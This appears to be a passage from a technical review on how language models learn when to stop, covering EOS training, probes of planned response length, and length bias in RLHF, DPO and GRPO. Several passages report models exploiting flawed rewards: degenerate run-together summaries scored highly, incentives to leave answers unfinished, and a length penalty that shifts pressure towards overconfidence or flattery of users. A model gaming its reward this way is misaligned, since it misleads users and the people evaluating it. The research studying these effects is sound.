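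| Longest training output | With EOS, stops by itself | With EOS, forced length | Without EOS, forced length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 26 actions | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 33 actions | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 40 actions | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With training outputs of up to 33 actions, forcing the output length raised the score from 0.45 to 0.74, so early stopping accounted for that part of the failure. Training without EOS raised the score to 0.99, so learning to stop had also made the content worse. Early stopping was the larger problem for small transformers, which at the same cutoff scored zero when they could end their own outputs, 0.77 at the forced length and 1.00 when trained without EOS.

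In SCAN, once EOS had become the most probable next token, the hidden states of the LSTM trained with EOS entered a cluster associated with EOS and stayed there, a pattern that Newman and colleagues call a length attractor. When forced to continue during evaluation, this LSTM tended to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones. The LSTM trained without EOS had no such cluster.

The result was much weaker in translation from German to English. Newman and colleagues trained networks on sentences of up to 10, 15 or 25 tokens and tested them on longer ones. At the 15-token cutoff, training without EOS raised the LSTM's BLEU score from 11.75 to 12.53 and the transformer's from 10.37 to 11.65. At the other cutoffs the differences were smaller, and some favoured the networks trained with EOS. Newman and colleagues suggest that removing EOS makes less difference in translation because ordinary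 sentences contain other clues to length. Stopping too soon still lowered scores. The LSTM trained with EOS scored 11.75 when its output length was forced, but only 7.24 when it chose its own endings. Part of that gap arises because the forced-length score used whichever length gave the best BLEU.

These networks were tiny, and each learned from a narrow range of lengths. A large language model trains on documents of widely varying length, so position is a less useful cue for when to stop. Training without EOS is not a practical remedy, because the resulting model can't end its own output. The experiments still show that learning when to stop can change a network's other representations.

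### Finding length in the hidden states

Later researchers used probes to look for information about length in much larger models. A probe is a simple formula trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states, while the model itself stays fixed. If a probe can predict the length of a response before the model has written it, the hidden states must contain some information about that length.

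In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the length of a model's response from its hidden states at the end of the prompt. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual length in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and more weakly in the corresponding base models. This difference would make sense if fine-tuning teaches a model how long answers of each kind usually are. The predictions were better for larger models in the same family. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were far less accurate than the probes.

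In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-7B before and after training it to meet requested word counts. Their method rewards the model for hitting the target and also trains it to count the words in its own outputs. Using 100 prompts that requested 128 to 512 words, they predicted the actual length of each response from a single hidden state. At the first generated token, the prediction failed in the early layers and improved sharply around layer 10 of 28. At the last token, it succeeded from layer 2 onward. The model trained with LARFT had the highest correlations at both points.

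Zhang and colleagues call the first result planning and the second awareness. But every prompt stated a target length, so the probe at the first token may partly have been detecting that instruction. This could also explain why the trained model scored higher. If a model follows instructions more closely, the requested length predicts the actual length better, even if the hidden states represent the request no better than before. The probe at the last token measures something easier, because the text has already been written and can be counted.

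Another of their experiments suggests that representing length and controlling it are different abilities. Training models only to count words barely changed how well they met length targets. One Llama model's score went from 40.9 to 40.7, and one Qwen model's from 46.0 to 46.8. But when reinforcement learning later rewarded models for hitting the target, those that had practiced counting scored about four points higher on average than those that hadn't.

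Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used stricter comparisons and mostly ordinary tasks with no requested length. Their probes were linear, meaning that each prediction was just a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school maths problems, the errors in predicting the total length from the prompt were:

| Method | Average error in tokens |
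|---|---|
| Always predict the median length | 58.7 |
| Use the prompt's length and wording | 50.5 |
| Probe the hidden states at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |

The prompt's surface features gave about half of the probe's improvement over the median. No method that uses only the prompt could predict length perfectly, because sampling gives answers of different lengths each time. The lengths of ten answers to the same problem typically differed from their own median by 30 tokens.

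A second probe predicted the number of tokens remaining at each point in the answer. Its average error on the same problems was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for a countdown from the first prediction. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 cases across models and tasks, so the hidden states usually contained more information about the remaining length as the answer developed.

Some of these changes were sudden. In a smaller Qwen model, the prediction jumped by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction. At comparable positions without the word, the prediction fell by about one token. The probe may have detected that more work was coming, or it may only have learned that "Wait" tends to appear in long answers. Merzouk and colleagues didn't distinguish between these explanations, and they found only 55 instances of the word.

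They also left out every answer that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. This removed less than 1% of Llama's answers to the grade-school problems, but between 31% and 37.5% of its answers to a set of harder reasoning tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence about runaway generation.

### What a probe shows about planning

A successful probe shows that response length is predictable from the hidden states, but not whether the model uses that information to decide when to stop. A reader can predict a short answer to "What is the capital of France?" without knowing anything about the model. Similarly, a hidden state that represents the topic, difficulty and expected format contains enough information to predict length, even if no part of the network computes it.

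To find out whether the information matters, researchers have to change it and observe the output. Merzouk and colleagues added or subtracted the probe's direction (the pattern of weights the probe had learned) at one layer of the Llama model as the model wrote. The average answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without intervention. This is better evidence than a correlation, but they didn't check whether a random direction would have had a similar effect or whether the answers were still correct. They avoid the word "plan" because the model can respond to this intervention without using the same information in normal operation.

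*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a more demanding test for the planning of individual words. It looks for internal features that represent a word before the model writes it, and checks whether they influence the text leading up to that word. Strengthening a feature for "dream", for example, often changed the preceding word to fit, producing "recurring dream" or "American dream". A comparable test for length would strengthen the signal for a short answer and check whether the model covers the same points more briefly. If the model just stopped halfway through its usual answer, the signal would affect stopping without organising the answer. Even clear evidence of planning would not show whether the model ends its response intentionally.

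### Short examples and short captions

Training on short examples can hide a model's ability to write longer text. *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) studies image-captioning models that combine an image-processing network with a language model that can write at length. But after fine-tuning on a standard set of short captions, these models describe most pictures in about ten words. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva attribute this brevity to a bias towards EOS that cross-entropy training introduces.

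In one test of the idea, the model writes an image caption, and the training program then slightly lowers the probability of the EOS token that ended it. This is the only training signal. The model gets neither longer captions to imitate nor a reward for accurate detail, so the method relies on its earlier training to continue the caption sensibly. Training changes only the part of the network that connects the image to the language model, and it uses very small steps because larger ones produced degenerate text.

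For comparison, they blocked EOS while the original, unchanged models were writing. The table gives each model's average caption length on one set of detailed pictures, with GPT-4's coherence rating (1 to 5) in brackets.

| Model | Original | EOS blocked | Trained against EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with OPT | 12 words (3.1) | 42 words (2.1) | 34 words (2.4) |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | 10 words (3.0) | 31 words (2.2) | 39 words (3.5) |
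| PaliGemma | 10 words (3.4) | 34 words (2.0) | 23 words (3.4) |

Blocking EOS mostly produced several short captions in a row. In one example, PaliGemma described two children hugging, then described them again in capital letters. After training against EOS, it wrote one sentence that also mentioned a house with lights in the background. The extra detail was often useful. When a search program used PaliGemma's captions to find the matching picture among 1,000 city scenes, its success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

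The longer captions also contained more mistakes. For BLIP-2 with FlanT5, the share of mentioned objects that didn't appear in the reference captions rose from 2.4% to 7.3%. Some of those objects may have been in the pictures, since the reference captions were short. But a second measure, which also used an object detector, showed more hallucination in all three models. Training for longer made both hallucination and repetition worse.

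BLIP-2 with OPT also lost coherence. Its developers had used the newline character as its stop token, although OPT's vocabulary has a different one. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva think this mismatch probably contributed, because OPT had learned little in its earlier training about using a newline to end a text.

The experiment supports the claim that these models could already write more detailed captions. It is less certain that "bias" describes the cause. Every training caption contains an EOS token, but so does every long caption in other datasets. The original models stopped after about ten words because their training captions were about that long, and the cross-entropy loss rewards matching the training captions. Their stopping probabilities were wrong only for a user who wanted more detail than those captions contained.

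## How human feedback changes when a model stops

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to end its answers where the example answers end, whether or not readers would have wanted more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually comes next, people compare pairs of whole answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any finished answer a single score. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. For a long time, the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the language model.

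The reward model learns from the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in score into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. A lead of half a point corresponds to 62%, one point to 73% and two points to 88%.

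Any effect human feedback has on when a model stops comes from differences in score between answers that end in different places. Nobody has to say where an answer should have ended.

### The score arrives with the last token

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment in which models learned to summarise Reddit posts. Their reward model processes the post, the summary and the EOS token, and the number it produces at EOS is the summary's score. It also produces a number at every earlier token, but those numbers are meaningless because training never corrects them. For a summary ending in "leave me alone?", the numbers at the last four tokens of text were −4.63, −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24, and the score at EOS was 0.65.

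PPO treats each token as an action with its own reward. As Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Back to Basics*, only the EOS token carries the reward model's score. Every token, including EOS, also carries a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started with:

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is EOS,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

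Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, in nats, how much two probability distributions differ. A token adds 0.1 nat to the logarithm if the policy gives it a probability about 10% higher than the starting model did.

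The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it was trained on. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs, small models drifted unusually far and wrote summaries with all the words run together. The reward model gave these summaries high scores, but GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, chose them over human summaries less than 20% of the time.

Every finished answer gets a score at EOS, and a bad answer may get a negative one, so the score isn't a bonus for stopping. Stopping at a given point is better than continuing only if the answer's score there is higher than the expected score from continuing, after the KL penalty.

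### What it costs to continue

Suppose an answer would score 2.0 if it ended now, and the model could add another 100 tokens. If each token costs 0.1 nat and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value that Huang and colleagues used, the extra penalty is

$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5.$$

Continuing is better if the longer answer's expected score is above 2.5. A half-point advantage corresponds to people preferring the longer answer 62% of the time, so even a mild preference for detail can be enough to favor continuing.

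The KL penalty for extra text depends on how unusual that text is for the starting model, and only indirectly on its length. If the starting model would have written much the same 100 tokens after continuing, those tokens add almost nothing to the penalty, and nearly all of it comes from not stopping. Suppose the starting model would have stopped here 90% of the time, and the trained model stops only 10% of the time. The probability of continuing has risen from 0.1 to 0.9, a log-ratio of $\log 9$, or 2.2 nats. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the one-time penalty for continuing is 0.11 points.

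PPO has no direct way to compare stopping with continuing, because each rollout does only one of them. It compares the result with a prediction instead. A second network, the value model, estimates the total reward still to come from any unfinished answer. The advantage of a token is the difference between the actual total and this estimate:

$$A_t = (r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T) - V(s_t),$$

where $T$ is the last step. PPO makes a token more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In practice, programs use a smoothed version that also draws on the value model's later estimates.

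Suppose the value model predicts a score of 1.0 at the end of a paragraph. If the language model stops there and its response scores 0.4, the stop token has an advantage of −0.6, and the language model becomes less likely to stop in similar places. If the response scores 1.5, the advantage is 0.5 and stopping becomes more likely. If the value model had predicted 2.0, the same score of 1.5 would have made stopping less likely.

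Ahmadian and colleagues argue that these estimates for unfinished answers are unnecessary because the reward model scores only complete answers. They treat the whole answer as a single action. For each prompt, the model generates several answers, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the others. Every token in an answer has the same advantage. Dropping the estimates did not reduce performance in their experiments, and it made training simpler and faster.

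This version shows clearly how feedback can lengthen answers. Suppose a model writes two answers to a prompt, one of 50 tokens that scores 1 and one of 150 tokens that scores 2. Their advantages are −1 and +1. The update lowers the probability of stopping where the short answer stopped. It also raises the probability of continuing at each of the long answer's 150 positions and of stopping after the last one. If longer answers score higher across many prompts, the model learns to stop later, even though the reward has no term for length.

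### A penalty for answers that never end

If a rollout reaches its length limit without an EOS token, the reward model still produces a score at the last token, but that score is meaningless. Developers therefore often replace it with a fixed penalty, a method known as the EOS trick. Huang and colleagues believe that OpenAI's original program gave −1 to any summary without an EOS token within 48 tokens. Some other implementations use −10.

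According to Huang and colleagues, the trick gives every rollout a defined reward and also encourages the model to finish within the limit. For the second purpose, the penalty has to be low enough. Let $s$ be the score of a finished answer, $p$ the reward for a truncated one, and $c$ the extra KL cost of writing on to the limit. Finishing is better if

$$s > p - c, \quad\text{or}\quad p < s + c.$$

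The extra deduction $c$ can be close to zero, so it is safest to set $p$ below the score of even a poor finished answer. Otherwise, a model that has started an answer badly scores higher by rambling until the program cuts it off.

Giving unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1 can reward a model for not finishing. Huang and colleagues adjusted their reward models so that human-written summaries scored 0 on average, but individual scores varied widely. For one post, the human summary scored −1.66, and a complete summary by the supervised model scored −3.42. The supervised model would have gained 2.4 points by leaving that summary unfinished and scoring −1. A fixed score of −10 would have removed that incentive.

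The −1 penalty can still work in practice, because a model that can write good summaries scores higher by finishing one than by rambling. After PPO, the model's summary of the same post scored 2.87, far above −1. The supervised model also already had a strong tendency to produce EOS, so avoiding it for the whole rollout would have increased the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues' final models always ended their summaries with EOS. The risk that a model learns to avoid EOS is greatest early in training or on prompts where every answer it can write scores badly.

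A very low penalty has a cost too, because it makes continuing risky. Suppose an answer scores 1.0 if it ends now and 1.5 if the model adds a useful paragraph and then stops. If $r$ is the risk of hitting the limit first, continuing pays when

$$1.5(1-r) + pr > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad r < \frac{0.5}{1.5-p}.$$

Changing $p$ from $-1$ to $-10$ lowers the maximum acceptable risk from 20% to about 4%. A large penalty meant to prevent runaway generation can therefore encourage the model to stop too early when the limit is tight.

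### How much of the improvement was length

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF made answers longer, but many regarded this as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement came from length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with votes deciding which answer counts as better. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them after being told to be unhelpful or something similar.

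To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into groups spanning 20 tokens and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length. If $\ell$ is the length of an answer and $L$ is a target, the reward was

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens. The win rates in the table show how often a panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before PPO.

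| Dataset | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers, and only about 2% came from other changes. The 2% is a rough estimate because few answers from before PPO were similar in length to those from after it. In another run with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share not due to length was 15%. On Stack, answers had less room to grow because they were already near the length limit.

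A preference for long answers among the judges would not fully explain the length-only results. Singhal and colleagues had the original WebGPT model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length-only reward won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Without the KL penalty, the trained model's answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. They suggest that the penalty rules out padding and repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

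They then tried to stop the growth during PPO. The results on WebGPT, with win rates against ordinary PPO rather than the starting model, were:

| Change to PPO | Mean tokens | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 50% |
| Rescale the rewards | 128 | 49% |
| Leave out the longest answers | 127 | 48% |
| Triple the KL penalty | 120 | 45% |
| Subtract a penalty for length | training failed | – |

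The first two changes nearly halved answer length with little loss of quality. But on RLCD, rescaling reduced the win rate to 41%, and leaving out long answers made training fail on both RLCD and Stack. A length penalty worked only on RLCD. In every successful run, answers were still longer than before PPO.

### Where the length bias comes from

The preference data contain only a modest bias towards length. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. But among answers to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

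Singhal and colleagues examined individual training pairs to see how a small bias toward length in the data became a large one in the reward model's scores. For most pairs, the model never learned to score the two answers very differently. In most of the pairs it did separate confidently, people had preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually given the higher score to a longer answer that people had rejected. Length is easy to detect, and a reward model that can't learn what else made an answer better can still reduce its loss a little by using length.

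Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On Stack, it gave the best outcome in the study. Answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Another approach trained the reward model to prefer an answer to the right question over an answer to a different question. This halved the correlation with length on WebGPT without reducing accuracy.

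Longer answers can contain more information. A reader who asks how vaccines work may well prefer three paragraphs to one sentence, and a reward model that learns this preference is working as intended. Singhal and colleagues accept this point, but they object that PPO improved little apart from length, especially on WebGPT. The bias is also harder to define if people value detail, because a perfect reward model would then give longer answers somewhat higher scores on average, and removing the effect of length entirely would make it worse.

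### Reward models that now penalise length

Many corrections for length bias have assumed that each extra token adds the same amount to the score. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, sometimes falling slightly. Subtracting a fixed amount per token would therefore correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones. Zhao and colleagues instead retrained the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve.

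The table shows how often their reward models picked the answer that people had preferred.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, which shows that an average can hide the bias. The uncorrected Gemma reward model did worse than chance when people had preferred the shorter answer. Zhao and colleagues then had a language model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With the corrected Gemma model, the chosen answers averaged 123 tokens instead of 179, and their win rate, adjusted for the judge's preference for length, rose from 62.9% to 66.7%. Zhao and colleagues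 acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers, so a correlation of zero may be the wrong target.

Some newer reward models have moved too far in the other direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on grade-school maths, where an answer can grow without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer and a right answer, both averaging under 200 words, and a wordier version of the right answer, averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether the right answer was short or wordy.

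None of the five reward models passed. An older model chose the right answer only about half the time when it was of normal length, but much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models favored concise answers instead, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. Using such a reward model in RLHF would train the policy to stop earlier, even when a fuller answer would be just as correct.

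Fein and colleagues average the reward model's hidden states over wordy answers and over concise ones, take the difference as a direction that represents wordiness, and remove the component along that direction before the model calculates its score. This narrowed the gap in both kinds of model without lowering accuracy at normal length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. It covers both length and formatting features, such as the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold phrases.

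### What a shorter answer leaves out

Correcting for length can create a different problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO, a relative of PPO whose treatment of length has effects of its own, and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. As the penalty rose, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
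|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

RLHF without the length penalty left both confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged, so the penalty was responsible for the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, so a test limited to those questions would not have detected the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging. Dropping a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" shortens the answer, which reduces the penalty, and it also tends to raise the reward model's score because reward models tend to favor confident answers.

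They call this reward bias substitution, because the pressure to exploit the reward moves from length to another feature. That feature could also be agreement with the user. Among 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts in which they had been at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattery, although Lamparth and colleagues found no reliable increase in it in their training experiment.

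Developers usually check a correction to a reward model by scoring a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training moves the policy towards answers outside the fixed set, and the answers it reaches depend on the starting model. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery along with correctness.

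Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases such as reward models' preference for longer answers, and found none that reported enough evidence to establish success. Twelve showed better results after training but hadn't measured what else had changed. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. One earlier method cut the correlation between length and score across a whole set of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt after this correction, the four leading reward models they tested gave lower scores to longer answers. This affects when the model being trained stops, because training compares each of its answers with its other answers to the same prompt.

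*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in training on competition maths problems with scores from a learned critic. Whether the policy's answers became longer or shorter depended on how strongly the researchers corrected for length. Long answers in the critic's data were less often correct, so only part of its tendency to score them lower was bias. As of late 2026, developers can use the reward to make a model stop earlier or later, but they have no established way to remove the length bias and be sure that no other bias has replaced it.

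### When preference training rewards an early ending

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable relative to the starting model. Every token in both answers, including EOS, contributes to the loss, and there is no single score at the end.

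SimPO, a later method, also drops the comparison with the starting model. It scores each answer by its log-probability divided by its length, the correction that translation systems used against short outputs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\beta$ is now a scaling factor, and $\gamma$ is the lead that the preferred answer should have.

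In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue that dividing by length can itself lead to premature stopping. Later tokens tend to be easier for a language model to predict, because the earlier text has already settled the topic and style. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of scored answers, the average log-probability per token rose with length for two base models. Suppose a rejected answer averages −0.8 per token at 200 tokens but would average −1.2 if it stopped after 50. Training is supposed to lower the rejected answer's score, and ending the answer at 50 tokens does that without the model learning why it was bad.

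Gupta and colleagues conjecture that length and predictability are linked, but the link may fail for incoherent text or unfamiliar subjects. They also assume that training can change the length of rejected answers. In a fixed dataset, those answers are already written, so training can change only the probabilities of their tokens. The argument fits better when the model writes new answers for each round of training, because its rejected answers can then get shorter over time.

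When the training data is fixed, dividing by length also gives the endings of short answers much more influence, because the stop token makes up one twentieth of the average in a 20-token answer but only one two-hundredth in a 200-token answer. This encourages early stops if short answers usually win in the data and discourages them if short answers usually lose.

### Training the stop token directly

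Gupta and colleagues' method, REFA, adds a term to the loss that acts on the EOS probability. For each answer $y$ to a prompt, let $h_{\text{end}}(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to EOS where that answer ends. The added term is

$$\lambda \sum_{y} h_{\text{end}}(y)\,\max(0,\, L_{\max} - |y|),$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest answer to the prompt and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the answers have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, the term multiplies their EOS probabilities by 200, 100 and 0. Training therefore pushes down the stopping probability most at the end of the shortest answer. It does so whether that answer was good or bad, so a correct and concise answer also counts as ending too soon.

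On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to 805 questions, the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

| Method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| REFA, one round | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| SPPO, three rounds | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| REFA, three rounds | 60.3% | 52.2% |

SPPO is another method that trains on the model's new answers in each round. REFA's lead doesn't show how much the EOS term contributed, because REFA also compares whole groups of good and bad answers instead of single pairs. The gap between REFA's two win rates after three rounds suggests that longer answers accounted for some of the gain.

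A more direct test used a Mistral model and varied only $\lambda$. Answers became longer as $\lambda$ increased, and a moderate value gave the best balance of win rate and length. These results show that the term controls length and that some extra length helped, but they don't show that the original short answers came from the shortcut Gupta and colleagues describe.

An example in the REFA paper shows the opposite risk, that a model keeps writing after its answer is complete. Asked for an email inviting friends to dinner, the SimPO model wrote the invitation and signed off. The REFA model signed off, added another cheerful line, signed off again, and then added a suggestion about including a GIF and a note about adjusting the tone.

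Another version of the term, $-\lambda \log h_{\text{end}}(y)$, makes answers shorter by raising the EOS probability where each answer ended. This is the EOS token's part of the ordinary supervised loss, applied to both good and bad answers. As $\lambda$ increased, average length fell steadily, while the length-adjusted win rate rose until $\lambda$ reached about 0.1 and then declined.

A third version aims for a fixed budget of $b$ tokens. With $h_t$ as the EOS probability at token $t$, it adds

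$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t=1}^{b-1} h_t - \frac{1}{|y|-b}\sum_{t=b+1}^{|y|} h_t\right),$$

which penalises probability on EOS before the budget and rewards it afterwards. Gupta and colleagues tried budgets of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens. In each case, a larger $\lambda$ brought the average length closer to the budget, but enforcing it too strictly lowered the win rate. Questions differ in how much they need, and a model trained towards 512 tokens may keep writing after it has fully answered a question that needed 50.

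## Response length when rewards come from checkable answers

A program can grade some answers without a human judge or a reward model. It can compare the final number in a maths answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, and return a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train reasoning models. The reward is not based on length, yet answers often grow by thousands of tokens during training and sometimes shrink to almost nothing.

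The growth drew attention with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained in this way directly from a base model. Its responses became steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to check and correct its own work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training formula may have caused part of the growth. It also reports that the base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning.

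### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek's training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the checking program gives each one a reward $R_i$. Every token in an answer has the same advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}.$$

In a group of eight answers with four right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't directly affect the model, except through any KL penalty.

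Training then maximises

$$J = \frac{J_1 + \cdots + J_G}{G}, \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} m_{i,t},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and each token contributes

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Raising this ratio for tokens in good answers and lowering it for tokens in bad ones increases $J$. The clip function removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a small amount in one update.

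### What dividing by length does to the stop token

The factor $1/|y_i|$ gives each token in an answer of length $|y_i|$ and advantage $A_i$ a weight of $A_i/|y_i|$. With an advantage of −1, training pushes down the probability of the stop token with a weight of 0.01 in a wrong 100-token answer, but only 0.001 in a wrong 1,000-token answer. With an advantage of +1, the push is upward and is again stronger for the shorter answer.

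GRPO favours shorter responses when the answer is right and longer ones when it is wrong, as Liu, Chen and colleagues point out. Suppose a model has made a mistake it won't recover from, and is equally likely to stop at 100 tokens or carry on to 1,000. Training lowers the probability of stopping with a weight of 0.01 and the probability of continuing with a weight of 0.001, so probability moves from stopping to continuing, although continuing doesn't help. If the model had already solved the problem, the same weights would have favoured stopping.

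A truncated answer contains no EOS token, so training can't directly raise or lower the probability of stopping. If the answer was wrong, training lowers the probability of the tokens it contains, which slightly raises the probability of every alternative, including EOS. But the EOS score rises in proportion to the probability of stopping at that position. If that probability is 0.001, the increase is scaled by a thousandth of the sampled token's weight, which is already small. Truncated failures alone therefore do little to teach a model to stop, and if every answer in the group fails, the advantages are zero and even this small effect disappears.

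### Giving every token the same weight

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a fix called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by each answer's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In the example of the unrecoverable mistake, stopping and continuing now have equal weights, and the two pushes cancel on average.

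When a small Qwen model was trained on competition maths, its answers grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this later growth and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter. Some of the growth was therefore useful, and some came from GRPO's division by answer length.

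The same division was common in programs for PPO, the older algorithm, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source programs they checked. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every packed sequence has the same length.

DAPO, another 2025 method, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, write its objective as

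$$J = \frac{1}{|y_1| + \cdots + |y_G|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} m_{i,t}.$$

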